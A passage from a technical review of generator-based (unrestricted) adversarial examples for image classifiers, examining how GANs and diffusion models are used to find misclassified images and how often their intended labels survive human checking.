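| 3 | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| 7 | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| All | 86.6% | 88.8% |

The digit 1 stands out because people did not read a 1 in more than half of the images counted as the first classifier's errors on that digit. A plausible reason is that a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to draw one that a good classifier misreads. A search for an image that the classifier doesn't label as a 1 may therefore end on a stroke that is no longer a 1.

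Such failures depend on the generator and the kind of picture. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes an attack on photographs of scenes and objects using StyleGAN, a later and more capable GAN. In that study, 99.2% of majority votes matched the intended label.

The AC-GAN attack broke neither certificate, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because every real error it found lies outside the certified balls around digits of the same class.

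To measure how far such images can fall outside the certified radius, Dunn and colleagues took ten digits that their GAN had generated to attack certified classifiers and compared them with every training image. They chose digits that looked much like the training set. The smallest l∞ distance was 0.838, more than eight times the certified radius. Even the closest match by l0 distance differed at 508 of the 784 pixels.

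In a second experiment, Song and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of source and target classes. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and the CelebA task was to classify celebrities' faces as female or male.

| Dataset | Accuracy on original images | PGD success | Generator attack | Generator attack with noise |
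|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues use PGD as a rough guide to each classifier's robustness but warn against a direct comparison, since the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. The noise helped on SVHN but hurt on CelebA. When it helps, the reason may be that the noise itself helps fool the classifier, so the search can stay closer to a code that produces a good image.

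A transfer experiment gives a better idea of how classifiers handle unusual digits. Song and colleagues took the images they had generated to attack the adversarially trained MNIST network, discarded those that human annotators judged invalid, and tested five other classifiers on the rest. They had not used these classifiers to choose the images, and the annotators had already confirmed the labels, so the results are ordinary accuracies on an unusual test set.

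| Classifier | Original digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

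The first network got all of these images wrong, while an ordinary ResNet, a standard image network, got 92.7% of the noiseless ones right. Most of the images therefore fooled the first network because of its own weaknesses, not because the digits are hard for classifiers in general. The certified networks did worst on the noiseless images. The Kolter and Wong network's fall to 63.0% does not contradict its certificate, because the noise could change a pixel by up to 0.3 and the digits underneath were new.

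### Is a disagreement usually the classifier's fault?

When the classifier's prediction differs from the requested class, either the generator or the classifier may be wrong. In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely to be wrong, but they present this as one possible explanation that needs strong assumptions.

The argument treats each network as linear near a given input, so that a matrix W converts a small change in the inputs into a change in the outputs. Suppose there are p inputs and q outputs, and the entries of W are independent random numbers no larger than K in size. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

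4εK · √(p(p · log 2 + log(1/δ))/q) + εKp

The bound rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator turns a short latent code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few class scores, so the bound is much lower for the generator. For a code of 128 numbers, an image of 784 pixels and ten classes, with ε = 0.1, K = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 14 for the generator and 161 for the classifier. Song and colleagues infer that the generator is more stable than the classifier. If a small change in the latent code z changes the classifier's prediction, the image probably still belongs to its original class and the classifier is wrong.

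The assumptions are doubtful for trained networks. The pixels along a pen stroke brighten and fade together, so the entries of a generator's matrix are not independent. The linear approximation holds only near one point, but the search takes hundreds of steps. Song and colleagues believe a similar result holds for non-linear networks but say they have not proved it.

The bound is also no tighter than one from simple arithmetic. The change in any one output is a sum of p products, none larger than εK, so it cannot exceed εKp, which is 12.8 for the generator and 78.4 for the classifier. This limit always holds and does not require independence. The square-root term only loosens it, and the apparent advantage of having many outputs comes entirely from that term.

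Even sharp upper bounds would not show which network's output changes more. Limits of 14 for the generator and 161 for the classifier are compatible with actual changes of 10 and 1. K may also differ between the networks, and their outputs have different units, brightness for the generator and class scores for the classifier. Even a small average change in the pixels can change the class, since a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. Inferring an unchanged label from a nearly unchanged picture therefore requires assuming truth proximity again.

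The conclusion cannot follow from the sizes of the networks. A perfect classifier could have the same numbers of inputs and outputs as any other classifier, but every disagreement between its label and the requested class would be due to an error by the generator.

The share of disagreements that come from the generator's errors depends on how often each network fails. Suppose a generator draws the requested digit 99% of the time and a classifier is right about 99% of digits. Out of 10,000 requests for a 7, about 9,900 images show a 7, and the classifier mislabels 99 of them. The other 100 images show something else, and if they are readable digits, the classifier correctly disagrees with the request on about 99. Half of all the disagreements then come from the generator's errors. If the classifier were right about 99.9% of digits, that share would rise to about 90%. These figures apply to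 random codes, and a search that pushes z towards disagreement could change the proportions in either direction.

The measurements support the conclusion only in some cases. Success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% mean that most disagreements in those two experiments were classifier errors. For the digit 1 and the first classifier, the rate was 48.3%, although the networks had the same dimensions as for every other digit. When Dunn and colleagues selected images from an ordinary GAN that a certified classifier labelled differently from the intended label, people agreed with the intended label for 66% of them, or 58% when the classifier had to return a particular wrong digit.

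### Retraining the generator

Dunn and colleagues change the generator instead of searching its latent codes. They continue training a pretrained GAN with an extra term that rewards the generator when the classifier disagrees with the requested class. The trained generator then produces adversarial images directly, which makes their attack 400 to 2,000 times faster than earlier work. The extra term needs a true label for every image generated during training. They use the requested class as that label and acknowledge that this is an assumption.

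This kind of training makes the assumption less reliable, because the easiest way to get a classifier to label a requested 8 as a 3 is to draw a 3. Dunn and colleagues compared how the realism and misclassification goals changed the generator's weights. When they trained a GAN from scratch, the two goals came to push the weights in almost exactly opposite directions. The share of misclassified images could rise to nearly 100% while the images became noticeably unrealistic, and Dunn and colleagues note that the correct label may then change.

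They reduced the conflict by starting from a GAN that already made realistic images and applying the extra term at only a random subset of training steps. Crowd workers then checked the labels. In the untargeted attack on a certified MNIST classifier, 80% of the images showed the requested digit.

The method also works on BigGAN, the ImageNet generator. Within 40 training steps, the classifier disagreed with the requested class more than 99% of the time. This could be because the classifier was fooled or because the images were degraded. In the targeted attacks on ImageNet, the Inception Score, an automatic rating of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12.

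### Diffusion models: AdvDiff

Later attacks replaced GANs with diffusion models, which build an image from noise over many steps and so give the attacker many chances to intervene. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, define their adversarial examples as generated images for which

y ≠ f(x)

where y is the requested class. The formula is the one that Song and colleagues derived for an ideal generator, but here it serves as the definition for a real one. If someone requests a mushroom, the model draws a lemon and the classifier answers "lemon", the image qualifies. The accompanying text does add that people should still see the image as a member of class y.

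Dai and colleagues call this failure a flipped label and attribute it to how GAN attacks search. A GAN learns to make pictures from latent codes drawn at random from a bell curve, and an attack moves the code to regions that training didn't cover. Because the code has few dimensions, a small move can change the picture a great deal, sometimes turning it into a picture of the target class. They note that the attack success rate, the share of images that the classifier does not label as requested, cannot reveal flipped labels.

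AdvDiff combines two influences at every denoising step. The first comes from the diffusion model. It estimates the noise in the current image twice, once knowing the requested class and once not, and the difference between the estimates points towards images of that class. The method exaggerates this difference, which pulls the image towards y. The second influence comes from the classifier under attack:

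x*₍ₜ₋₁₎ = x₍ₜ₋₁₎ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Here x₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the image after a denoising step, σₜ is the noise strength at that step, s is a weight, and p_f(y_a | x) is the classifier's probability for the target class y_a. The gradient nudges the image towards one that the classifier labels y_a. When the image is finished, AdvDiff can also use the classifier's output on it to adjust the starting noise and run the process again.

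The intended label therefore depends on the diffusion model pulling the image towards y more strongly than the classifier pulls it towards y_a. Dai and colleagues argue that many tiny nudges disturb the picture less than one large change to a GAN's code, so flipped labels are rare. They evaluate the method by attack success and image quality, expecting the quality measures to reveal failures that success rates miss. Quality measures can detect distorted pictures but not flipped labels, because a sharp, natural photograph of a lemon scores well even if the request was for a mushroom. They did report a flip rate for MNIST, which later work cites as 10%.

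### Diffusion models: NatADiff

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) observe in *NatADiff* that AdvDiff-style guidance often produces almost the same image the diffusion model would have made without the attack, plus a faint pattern that fools the classifier. In effect, the method perturbs a generated image, as the noise-augmented attack of Song and colleagues does deliberately.

Collins and colleagues wanted to generate images that resemble the ordinary photographs classifiers get wrong. Those photographs often contain something typical of the wrong class. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore steers the image towards a mixture of the true and wrong classes. It gives Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, two prompts. One names the true class, such as "burger", and the other names both, as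 in "banana and burger". A weight μ, set to 0.2, controls the influence of the second prompt, and at μ = 0 the method reduces to AdvDiff-type guidance.

Before computing the classifier's gradient, the method applies several transformations to the image and averages the classifier's scores, which weakens any faint pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. It also adds noise back at some stages and repeats the denoising, so that the generative model can repair damage to the image.

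The text prompt sets the intended label, but an image generated from the mixed prompt may not match it. Collins and colleagues found that with larger values of μ, the image sometimes showed the adversarial class instead of the true one. They tested their chosen value with 22 people, who each saw 60 images from 148 easily recognised ImageNet classes. The participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the adversarial class in 7% and neither in 2%.

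The main measurement was again the share of images to which classifiers did not give the intended label. Untargeted attacks designed against the ResNet-50 network succeeded 99.3% of the time on that network and 68.2% on average over nine classifiers. AdvDiff-type guidance succeeded 99.9% of the time on ResNet-50 and 45.7% on average. The 22.5-point improvement in transfer is much larger than the 9% of labels that failed the human check, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain it.

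The absolute rates are harder to interpret. In targeted attacks with AdvDiff-type guidance, the search used one of three networks. Whichever it used, each of the other classifiers assigned a class other than the requested one to 26% to 40% of the images. The same classifiers erred on only 3% to 11% of ordinary photographs. The similarity of the rates across the three networks suggests that some of the generated pictures were unclear or untypical examples of the requested class, regardless of the attack's effect.

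Poor image quality can make an attack look stronger than it is. The highest average success rate in the comparison, 73.2%, came from targeted NatADiff attacks designed against ViT-H, the largest classifier. These images also had the worst quality scores, and Collins and colleagues say that visible artefacts inflated the success rate. The human check covered only images made against ResNet-50, so it did not include these.

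### Back to a copied label

Many such attacks have not had even a small human check. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed image-based unrestricted attacks and found a need for more human evaluation. The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why that need remains.

This attack starts from one of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and copies its label. It converts the photograph into the diffusion model's latent representation, partly turns it into noise, and removes the noise in five steps under a prompt naming the original class. Between steps, it tries small changes to the latent representation and uses those that make the classifier under attack less confident in the right answer. The attacker needs only the probabilities the classifier outputs, not its weights or gradients.

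Chen and colleagues' attack used at most 720 queries per image and lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% on the original photographs to 12.1%. The best earlier attack, which did not query the target classifiers, lowered it to 17.7%. The new attack also had the better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), 59.6 against 72.0. FID compares the overall statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. It does not use the images' labels, so swapping the labels of all the burgers and bananas would leave it unchanged. Chen and colleagues also compared each altered image with its original using LPIPS and other automatic similarity measures, but none of their measurements involved asking a person what the altered image shows.

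The copied label has weaker support here than in a perturbation attack. Each latent change has a limit, but the final image can differ from the photograph by any amount in its pixels, so truth proximity no longer applies. The label is supported only by the diffusion model's tendency to follow the prompt. One variant of the attack works against that tendency by also steering each step towards the classifier's second choice, which lowers the average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% and worsens the FID to 67.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such steering can introduce features of the competing class, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from pictures that have changed class, on which the classifier's new answer is correct. They designed another variant to limit this problem.

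## How often is the label intended by the generator correct?

Chen and colleagues counted a success whenever the classifier's output differed from the label they had copied, so the reliability of their figures depends on how often that label was correct. Software testers have the same problem when a program generates their test images, and several teams have asked people to judge whether the intended label is correct. Among images that people could recognise, it was correct for between 9% and 100%, depending on the generator and the task.

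### The oracle problem in software testing

A software test needs an input, the program's output and some way to tell whether that output is correct. If a program returns 0.93 for the sine of 1.2 and nobody knows the right value, the test is useless. Testers call the means of judging the output a test oracle, a term that first appeared in William Howden's work in 1978. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that nearly four decades of research had made it much easier to generate inputs automatically, but that these advances did not help with checking the outputs. Without a specification to check against, a person has to do it, which is slow and expensive.

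Barr and colleagues compare practical oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A practical oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. A generator attack uses a simple practical oracle, which accepts the classifier's answer if it matches the class requested from the generator and rejects it otherwise. When the generator draws the wrong class, this oracle can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, so it is neither sound nor complete.

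Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids the need for a known answer by checking a relation between several outputs. For example, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a correct program must return the same value for 1.2 and for about 1.94. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, but the test does not show which. Both may be wrong even if they agree, so a program that returns 0 for every input passes. Barr and colleagues therefore class metamorphic testing as a partial oracle.

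"Small changes keep the label" is a metamorphic relation. It requires f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ lies within ε of x, and a classifier that violates it has a prediction-change adversarial example. As with the sine program, a classifier that gives every image the same label passes. The relation for sines is a theorem, but the one for images is an assumption about how people would label them. Tramèr and colleagues found this assumption to be false for many MNIST digits at commonly used values of ε. Where it is false, violating the relation doesn't prove that the classifier made an error. A class-conditional generator provides a different relation, that all images requested as a 7 should receive the same label. This relation is true only if the generator draws what the user requests.

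### Validity, label preservation and realism

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task. They separate this property from two others that are easy to confuse with it. Three of their test images show the difference:

- **No validity:** one tool brightened its starting image until it was almost completely white. People could not recognise anything in it, so it lies outside the oracle domain O.
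- **Validity without label preservation:** another tool started from a house number 5 and produced a picture that people read as a 1. The picture is a good house number, but the intended label is wrong.
- **Validity without realism:** a third tool redrew a house number as a black-and-white outline. It looks nothing like a photograph of a street, yet people can still recognise a house number in it.

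Testers disagree about how much realism matters, as Song and colleagues and their reviewer did. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) argue that a cartoon-like image may not be a proper test input even if people can identify the object in it. They measure realism separately from label preservation, so readers can apply either standard.

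### Five test generators, judged by people

Riccio and Tonella compared five published tools that search for images a classifier gets wrong:

- **DeepXplore** changes the brightness of an existing image or covers parts of it with small patches.
- **DLFuzz** adds noise to an existing image.
- **Sinvad** changes one number at a time in the latent code of a generative model.
- **Feature Perturbations** changes the values that a generative model computes in its first layers.
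- **DeepJanus** converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control the lines, and converts the result back into pixels.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Every tool except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to generate photographs, also produced 20 for ImageNet. The intended label was always "5" for digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Each image went to two of the 220 human assessors, who each chose a class or said that it showed none. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images whose two assessors disagreed about validity, which removed about a quarter of the house numbers.

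The last column of the table combines the two rates before it to give the share of the remaining images that were valid and matched the intended label. The classifier therefore really did misclassify these images.

| Task | Tool | Valid | Label preserved, among valid images | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
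| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
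| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Validity was usually high, but label preservation varied widely. People recognised a digit in 90% of Sinvad's house-number (SVHN) images, but saw the intended 5 in only 9% of those. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad changes images too much because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. By contrast, Song and colleagues' AC-GAN, which learns to draw a requested digit, preserved the intended digit in 84.2% of its SVHN images.

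Adding noise to an existing picture did not always preserve its label either. DLFuzz preserved 99% of labels on MNIST but only 50% on SVHN. Neither DLFuzz nor DeepXplore limits the total change, so many small steps can add up to a large one. The SVHN pictures are also small, blurred photographs of house numbers that may include parts of neighbouring digits, and people might not always give even the unaltered pictures their official labels. This cannot explain all of DLFuzz's loss, because DeepXplore preserved 79% of labels on SVHN.

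The ImageNet rates are the least certain. Feature Perturbations preserved the label in all 20 images, but a tool with a true preservation rate of 86% would do so about one time in twenty. Because each task used a single starting class, the study also doesn't show whether, for example, a 5 is harder to preserve than a 0.

### Why automatic validators miss a changed label

Asking people about every image is expensive, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both are out-of-distribution detectors, meaning that they detect images unlike the training data. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a short latent code and another rebuilds the image from that code. A VAE trained only on handwritten digits rebuilds digits well and unfamiliar pictures badly, so the validators reject an image if the rebuilt version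 is too poor.

SelfOracle sets the threshold so that the validator should reject only 0.01% of ordinary images. DAIV also needs a set of deliberately wrong images, such as pictures of clothing for a digit task, and chooses the threshold that best separates these from ordinary ones.

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time on the same average, because people judged most of the images valid. Across MNIST and ImageNet, both validators accepted all 25 images that people judged invalid. On MNIST, SelfOracle rejected 60 images that people could read, and DAIV rejected 138.

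These mistakes follow from what a VAE learns. Every MNIST training digit has a black background, so the VAE can reject a digit with a faint grey background, even though the grey makes no difference to a human reader. A VAE trained on ImageNet can make the opposite mistake, because the photographs contain so many colours and textures that it learns to rebuild almost anything, including a jumble of parts in which people see no object.

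Even a validator that judged validity perfectly could not detect a changed label, because it receives only the image and not the intended label. A clear picture of a 1 is valid whether the user requested a 1 or a 5, so the validator should accept it in both cases. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although 91% of the valid images in that set no longer matched their intended label.

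Training a separate VAE for each digit and checking the image against the one for the intended class would amount to adding a second classifier with errors of its own, because picking the VAE that best reconstructs an image is a way of classifying it.

Later validators' decisions also differ from people's. *Verifier-Guided Synthetic Augmentation for 3D Human Shape Generation* (2026) describes an automatic check on computer-generated body shapes. Six people judged shapes valid 83.4% of the time when the program had accepted them and 53.7% of the time when it had rejected them. The program's decisions therefore agree with people's to some extent, but they matched the majority vote on only 68.2% of the shapes that had one.

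Much research still doesn't use human labels. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of one branch of software testing, finds that researchers use both manual inspection and automatic measures of similarity to the starting image. Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on unrestricted adversarial examples did not evaluate image quality and that others used only automatic measures.

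### Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

The five tools differ in both the generative model and the search, so their results do not show which kind of model best preserves the intended label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They tested on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bear and pizza), with 364 human assessors.

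The search starts from a latent code whose image the classifier labels as intended. It makes 25 altered copies of the code and keeps the ten whose images come closest to being misclassified. It then combines and randomly alters these ten to replace the other 15, and repeats. It stops at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. Throughout, it keeps each number in the code within the range observed for that model. Maryam and colleagues ran the search with both a small and a large initial step size.

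With the large step, the search found a misclassified image for 97% to 100% of the starting codes, across all models and tasks. The table shows how two human assessors judged these images. The first figure in each cell is the share of misclassified images that both assessors judged valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that preserved the intended label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
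|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74%, 49% | 70%, 63% | 40%, 34% |
| SVHN | 39%, 31% | 36%, 50% | 23%, 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31%, 33% | 32%, 23% | 62%, 69% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100%, 64% | 84%, 32% | 94%, 56% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80%, 75% | 87%, 51% | 100%, 86% |

The validity rates are lower than Riccio and Tonella's partly because this study counts images on which the assessors disagreed as not valid, whereas the earlier study excluded them.

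The diffusion model, the newest kind of model tested, was a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on each dataset. It did well on CIFAR-10 and pizzas but came last on both digit tasks. People confirmed 4 of the 95 errors that the search reported with this model on SVHN, and 63 of the 73 on pizzas. The VAE's good ImageNet percentages come from very few images, because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas.

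Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps through the latent space destroy more labels. For the diffusion model on SVHN, label preservation fell from 58% with the small step to 18% with the large one, but for teddy bears it rose from 49% to 56%. They suggest that the requested class or text prompt, together with the limits on the latent code, keeps the image in the intended class.

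### Semantic drift in diffusion-made examples

When an attack steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier gets wrong, the picture may gradually lose the meaning that the prompt asked for. This is known as semantic drift. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address it in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. They replace the intended label with a written instruction and look for an image x such that

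x ∈ S(Text) and M(x) ∈ A(Text)

Here S(Text) is the set of images whose meaning matches the instruction, M is the model under attack, and A(Text) is the set of outputs that conflict with the instruction. Requiring an image to be in S(Text) serves the same purpose as requiring that its label be preserved. Nobody can write down S(Text), which is also true of the oracle's features in Wang, Gao and Qi's definition.

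Hu and colleagues trace some of the drift to how attacks search for adversarial images. An earlier method, SD-NAE, follows the classifier's gradient back through the whole diffusion process. The search may then succeed by fooling the diffusion model instead of the classifier, so the image no longer shows what the instruction describes. Hu and colleagues' method estimates the finished image from each intermediate stage and limits how far the attacked version may move from an ordinary one.

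An obvious way to check for drift is to ask another model, such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. Hu and colleagues object that this restricts the test to images on which the judging model is itself reliable. Instead, they require the generator to produce a second, non-adversarial image close to each adversarial one. They call it an exemplar, and count an attack only if the classifier labels the exemplar correctly:

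relative success = (pairs with a correct exemplar and a successful attack) / (pairs with a correct exemplar)

Suppose a generator makes 100 pairs and the classifier gets 80 of the exemplars right. If the adversarial partners of 40 of those exemplars fool it, the relative success rate is 50%. Counting only the pairs with a correctly classified exemplar removes many cases in which the generator could not draw the object.

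The adversarial image gets its label from its exemplar, which is reasonable only if the two look alike. For attacks designed against one ImageNet classifier, the average LPIPS distance between the two images was 0.031 for Hu and colleagues' method and 0.457 for SD-NAE, so copying the label is much harder to justify for SD-NAE. Even a small distance does not guarantee that the label is correct, because copying it still assumes truth proximity, with a perceptual measure in place of a norm. Hu and colleagues' main comparison uses only automatic measures, so it does not establish how often a person would accept the label.

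They also run a stricter test with coarser labels, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier misses the broader category. Normally, if the instruction is "great white shark", an answer of "tiger shark" would count as a success, although the two are hard to tell apart and a little drift could turn one into the other. With the same classifier, the stricter test lowered their own relative success rate from 62.0% to 47.9% and SD-NAE's from 47.4% to 31.8%.

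Weissl and colleagues asked people about the intended labels. Their method, HyNeA, generates an image with a diffusion model, then tunes an extra network attached to that model until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. A penalty discourages changes to the pixels. They compared HyNeA on ImageNet with GIFTbench, which searches a diffusion model's latent codes, and Mimicry, which mixes the latent codes of a GAN.

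| Method | Images misclassified | Label preserved | Unsure | Realism, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 78.7% | 2.5% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46.3% | 7.5% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | 82% to 95% | 28.7% | 7.5% | 0.39 |

HyNeA and GIFTbench both have a 100% misclassification rate, but people found the intended object much more often in HyNeA's images. The exact rates are uncertain because only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was modest, and GIFTbench's 46.3% is based on four images. In a separate experiment, FID correlated closely with human ratings of realism (rank correlation 0.82). This supports using FID in place of human ratings of realism, but not in place of human judgments about labels.

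The 91% that Collins and colleagues measured for NatADiff is higher than any of these rates, but they tested only easily recognised classes.

### Correcting a reported success rate

Suppose an attack makes 1,000 attempts to draw a 7 that the classifier mislabels, and reports 90% success. The classifier therefore gave 900 images some other label. People then look at these 900 and find that 180 of them, or 20%, do not show a 7. The remaining 720 are confirmed errors, and the corrected success rate is

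0.90 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.72

Still, 72% of the attempts produced an image that people read as a 7 and the classifier did not. This figure is not the classifier's error rate on unusual 7s in general, because the attack searched specifically for images that the classifier gets wrong.

The classifier could still have been wrong about any of the other 180 images, depending on what the image shows and what label the classifier gave it.

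| People see | Classifier's answer | Unrestricted adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | Yes, as intended |
| 1 | 1 | No, the classifier is right |
| 1 | 9 | Yes, but the true label is 1 instead of 7 |
| No digit | 1 | No, the image lies outside O |

The definition of A_u does not use the requested class, so the 100 images for which the classifier output "7" may also include real errors. Without further labelling, we can conclude only that between 720 and all 1,000 of the images are unrestricted adversarial examples.

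In a targeted attack, the classifier is more likely to be right when an image's true label has changed, because the image may well show the target class.

The correction has to use images on which the attack succeeded, because a random sample of the generator's output would contain too few of the mistakes that the search selects. Uncertainty in the human check also carries over to the corrected rate. If the 20% came from a random sample of 100 successful images, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, and the corrected rate would be between roughly 65% and 79%.

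Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) corrected their own results in *DILLEMA* for invalid pictures. Their system describes a photograph in words, has a language model change details that should not affect the label, such as a bird's colour, and redraws the picture with a diffusion model that follows the original outlines. On average, three classifiers mislabelled 47.0% of the new ImageNet pictures. People checked 100 pictures that one of the classifiers had mislabelled and considered 82.7% valid, so Baresi and colleagues lowered the average to 38.9%.

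Their other human check conflicts with this one. In a random sample of 300 new pictures, people found only one that no longer matched its label. The classifier used in the smaller check mislabelled 53.3% of the pictures, so about 160 of the 300 should have been among its errors. If 17.3% of those were invalid, people should have found about 28 invalid pictures, but they found one. People may have been asked different questions in the two checks. Until someone explains the gap, the true figure could be anywhere from 38.9% to nearly 47%.

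Correcting for lost labels can also change which attack looks best. On SVHN with the large step, the reported success rate of Maryam and colleagues' search was 100% of starting codes with the diffusion model and 98.8% with the GAN. When only errors that people confirmed are counted, the rates were 4% with the diffusion model and 18% with the GAN.

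## Who counts as the oracle, and how should it be asked?

A success rate that counts only the errors people confirm depends on which people the researcher asks and how. The definition of A_u doesn't account for this, because its oracle is a function o that gives each image in O one fixed label. Wang, Gao and Qi also assumed that the oracle makes no mistakes. Real annotators disagree, and their answers vary with the question, the options and the time they have to look.

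### Five workers and a majority vote

Song and colleagues recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each page showed ten images, with a button for every class and an "N/A" button under each image. The researchers told workers to click "N/A" if an image was not legitimate or did not belong to any class. Five workers labelled each image, and their majority vote became its true label.

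To check the procedure, the team ran it on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. They had also chosen to work with digits and the sex of a face because they considered these less ambiguous than the clothing in Fashion-MNIST or the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

Workers agreed less often about the adversarial images. An appendix shows that all five chose the same label for only a little over 40% to about 55% of them, depending on the dataset, with CelebA the highest.

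This alone does not make the majority unreliable. Suppose each worker independently gives the right label 85% of the time. All five would be right on only 44% of images (0.85⁵), but at least three would be right on 97%. The majority is less trustworthy if the dissent is concentrated on images that are hard to read, because another five workers might have voted the other way. The unanimity rate is consistent with both explanations. Showing the same images to a second group of five and counting how often the two majorities differ could distinguish them.

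The 99.6% figure is not conclusive because it comes from ordinary digits, and a search for images that a classifier gets wrong is likely to find odder-looking ones.

The "N/A" button combines two reasons for refusing a label, so a worker who sees a readable 7 on a fuzzy background could click "7" or "N/A" and follow the instructions either way. People may also be reluctant to use such an option. Fazlija and colleagues began their SCOOTER study with a colour-vision test in which one of the five pictures contained no digit. Many participants failed because they never chose "I don't see a digit", although all had said they were not colour-blind. If Song and colleagues' workers behaved similarly, some meaningless images were labelled as digits.

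### Counting the same votes under three rules

Suppose an attacker requests images of 7s, the classifier labels them all "1", and five workers then label each image. A majority rule requires three matching votes. The 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used requires four, because three out of five is only 60%. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that required all the judges to agree.

| Image | Votes | Majority | 70% | Unanimity |
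|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five for 7 | Error | Error | Error |
| 2 | Four for 7, one for 1 | Error | Error | No label |
| 3 | Three for 7, two for 1 | Error | No label | No label |
| 4 | Three for 7, two for N/A | Error | No label | No label |
| 5 | Four for 9, one for 7 | Error | Error | No label |
| 6 | Two for 7, two for 9, one for 4 | No label | No label | No label |
| 7 | Four for 1, one for 7 | Classifier correct | Classifier correct | No label |
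| 8 | Three for N/A, two for 7 | Outside O | No label | No label |
| **Adversarial examples** | | **5** | **3** | **1** |

The same votes yield five, three or one adversarial examples. Song and colleagues would count four, because they require the vote to match the requested class and people read image 5 as a 9.

Stricter rules do not always lower the error rate, because they also discard images that the classifier got right, such as image 7. Of the images that receive a digit, the classifier gets five out of six wrong under the majority rule, three out of four under the 70% rule, and the only remaining one under unanimity. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the rule and how many images it removed.

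Image 6 has no label under any of the three rules, but none of the five workers saw a 1, which was the classifier's answer. The classifier is therefore wrong whichever worker we take as the oracle. Judges can establish an error by agreeing that the classifier's answer is wrong, even if they disagree about the right one. None of the three rules uses this kind of agreement.

### Do people slip, or do they see different things?

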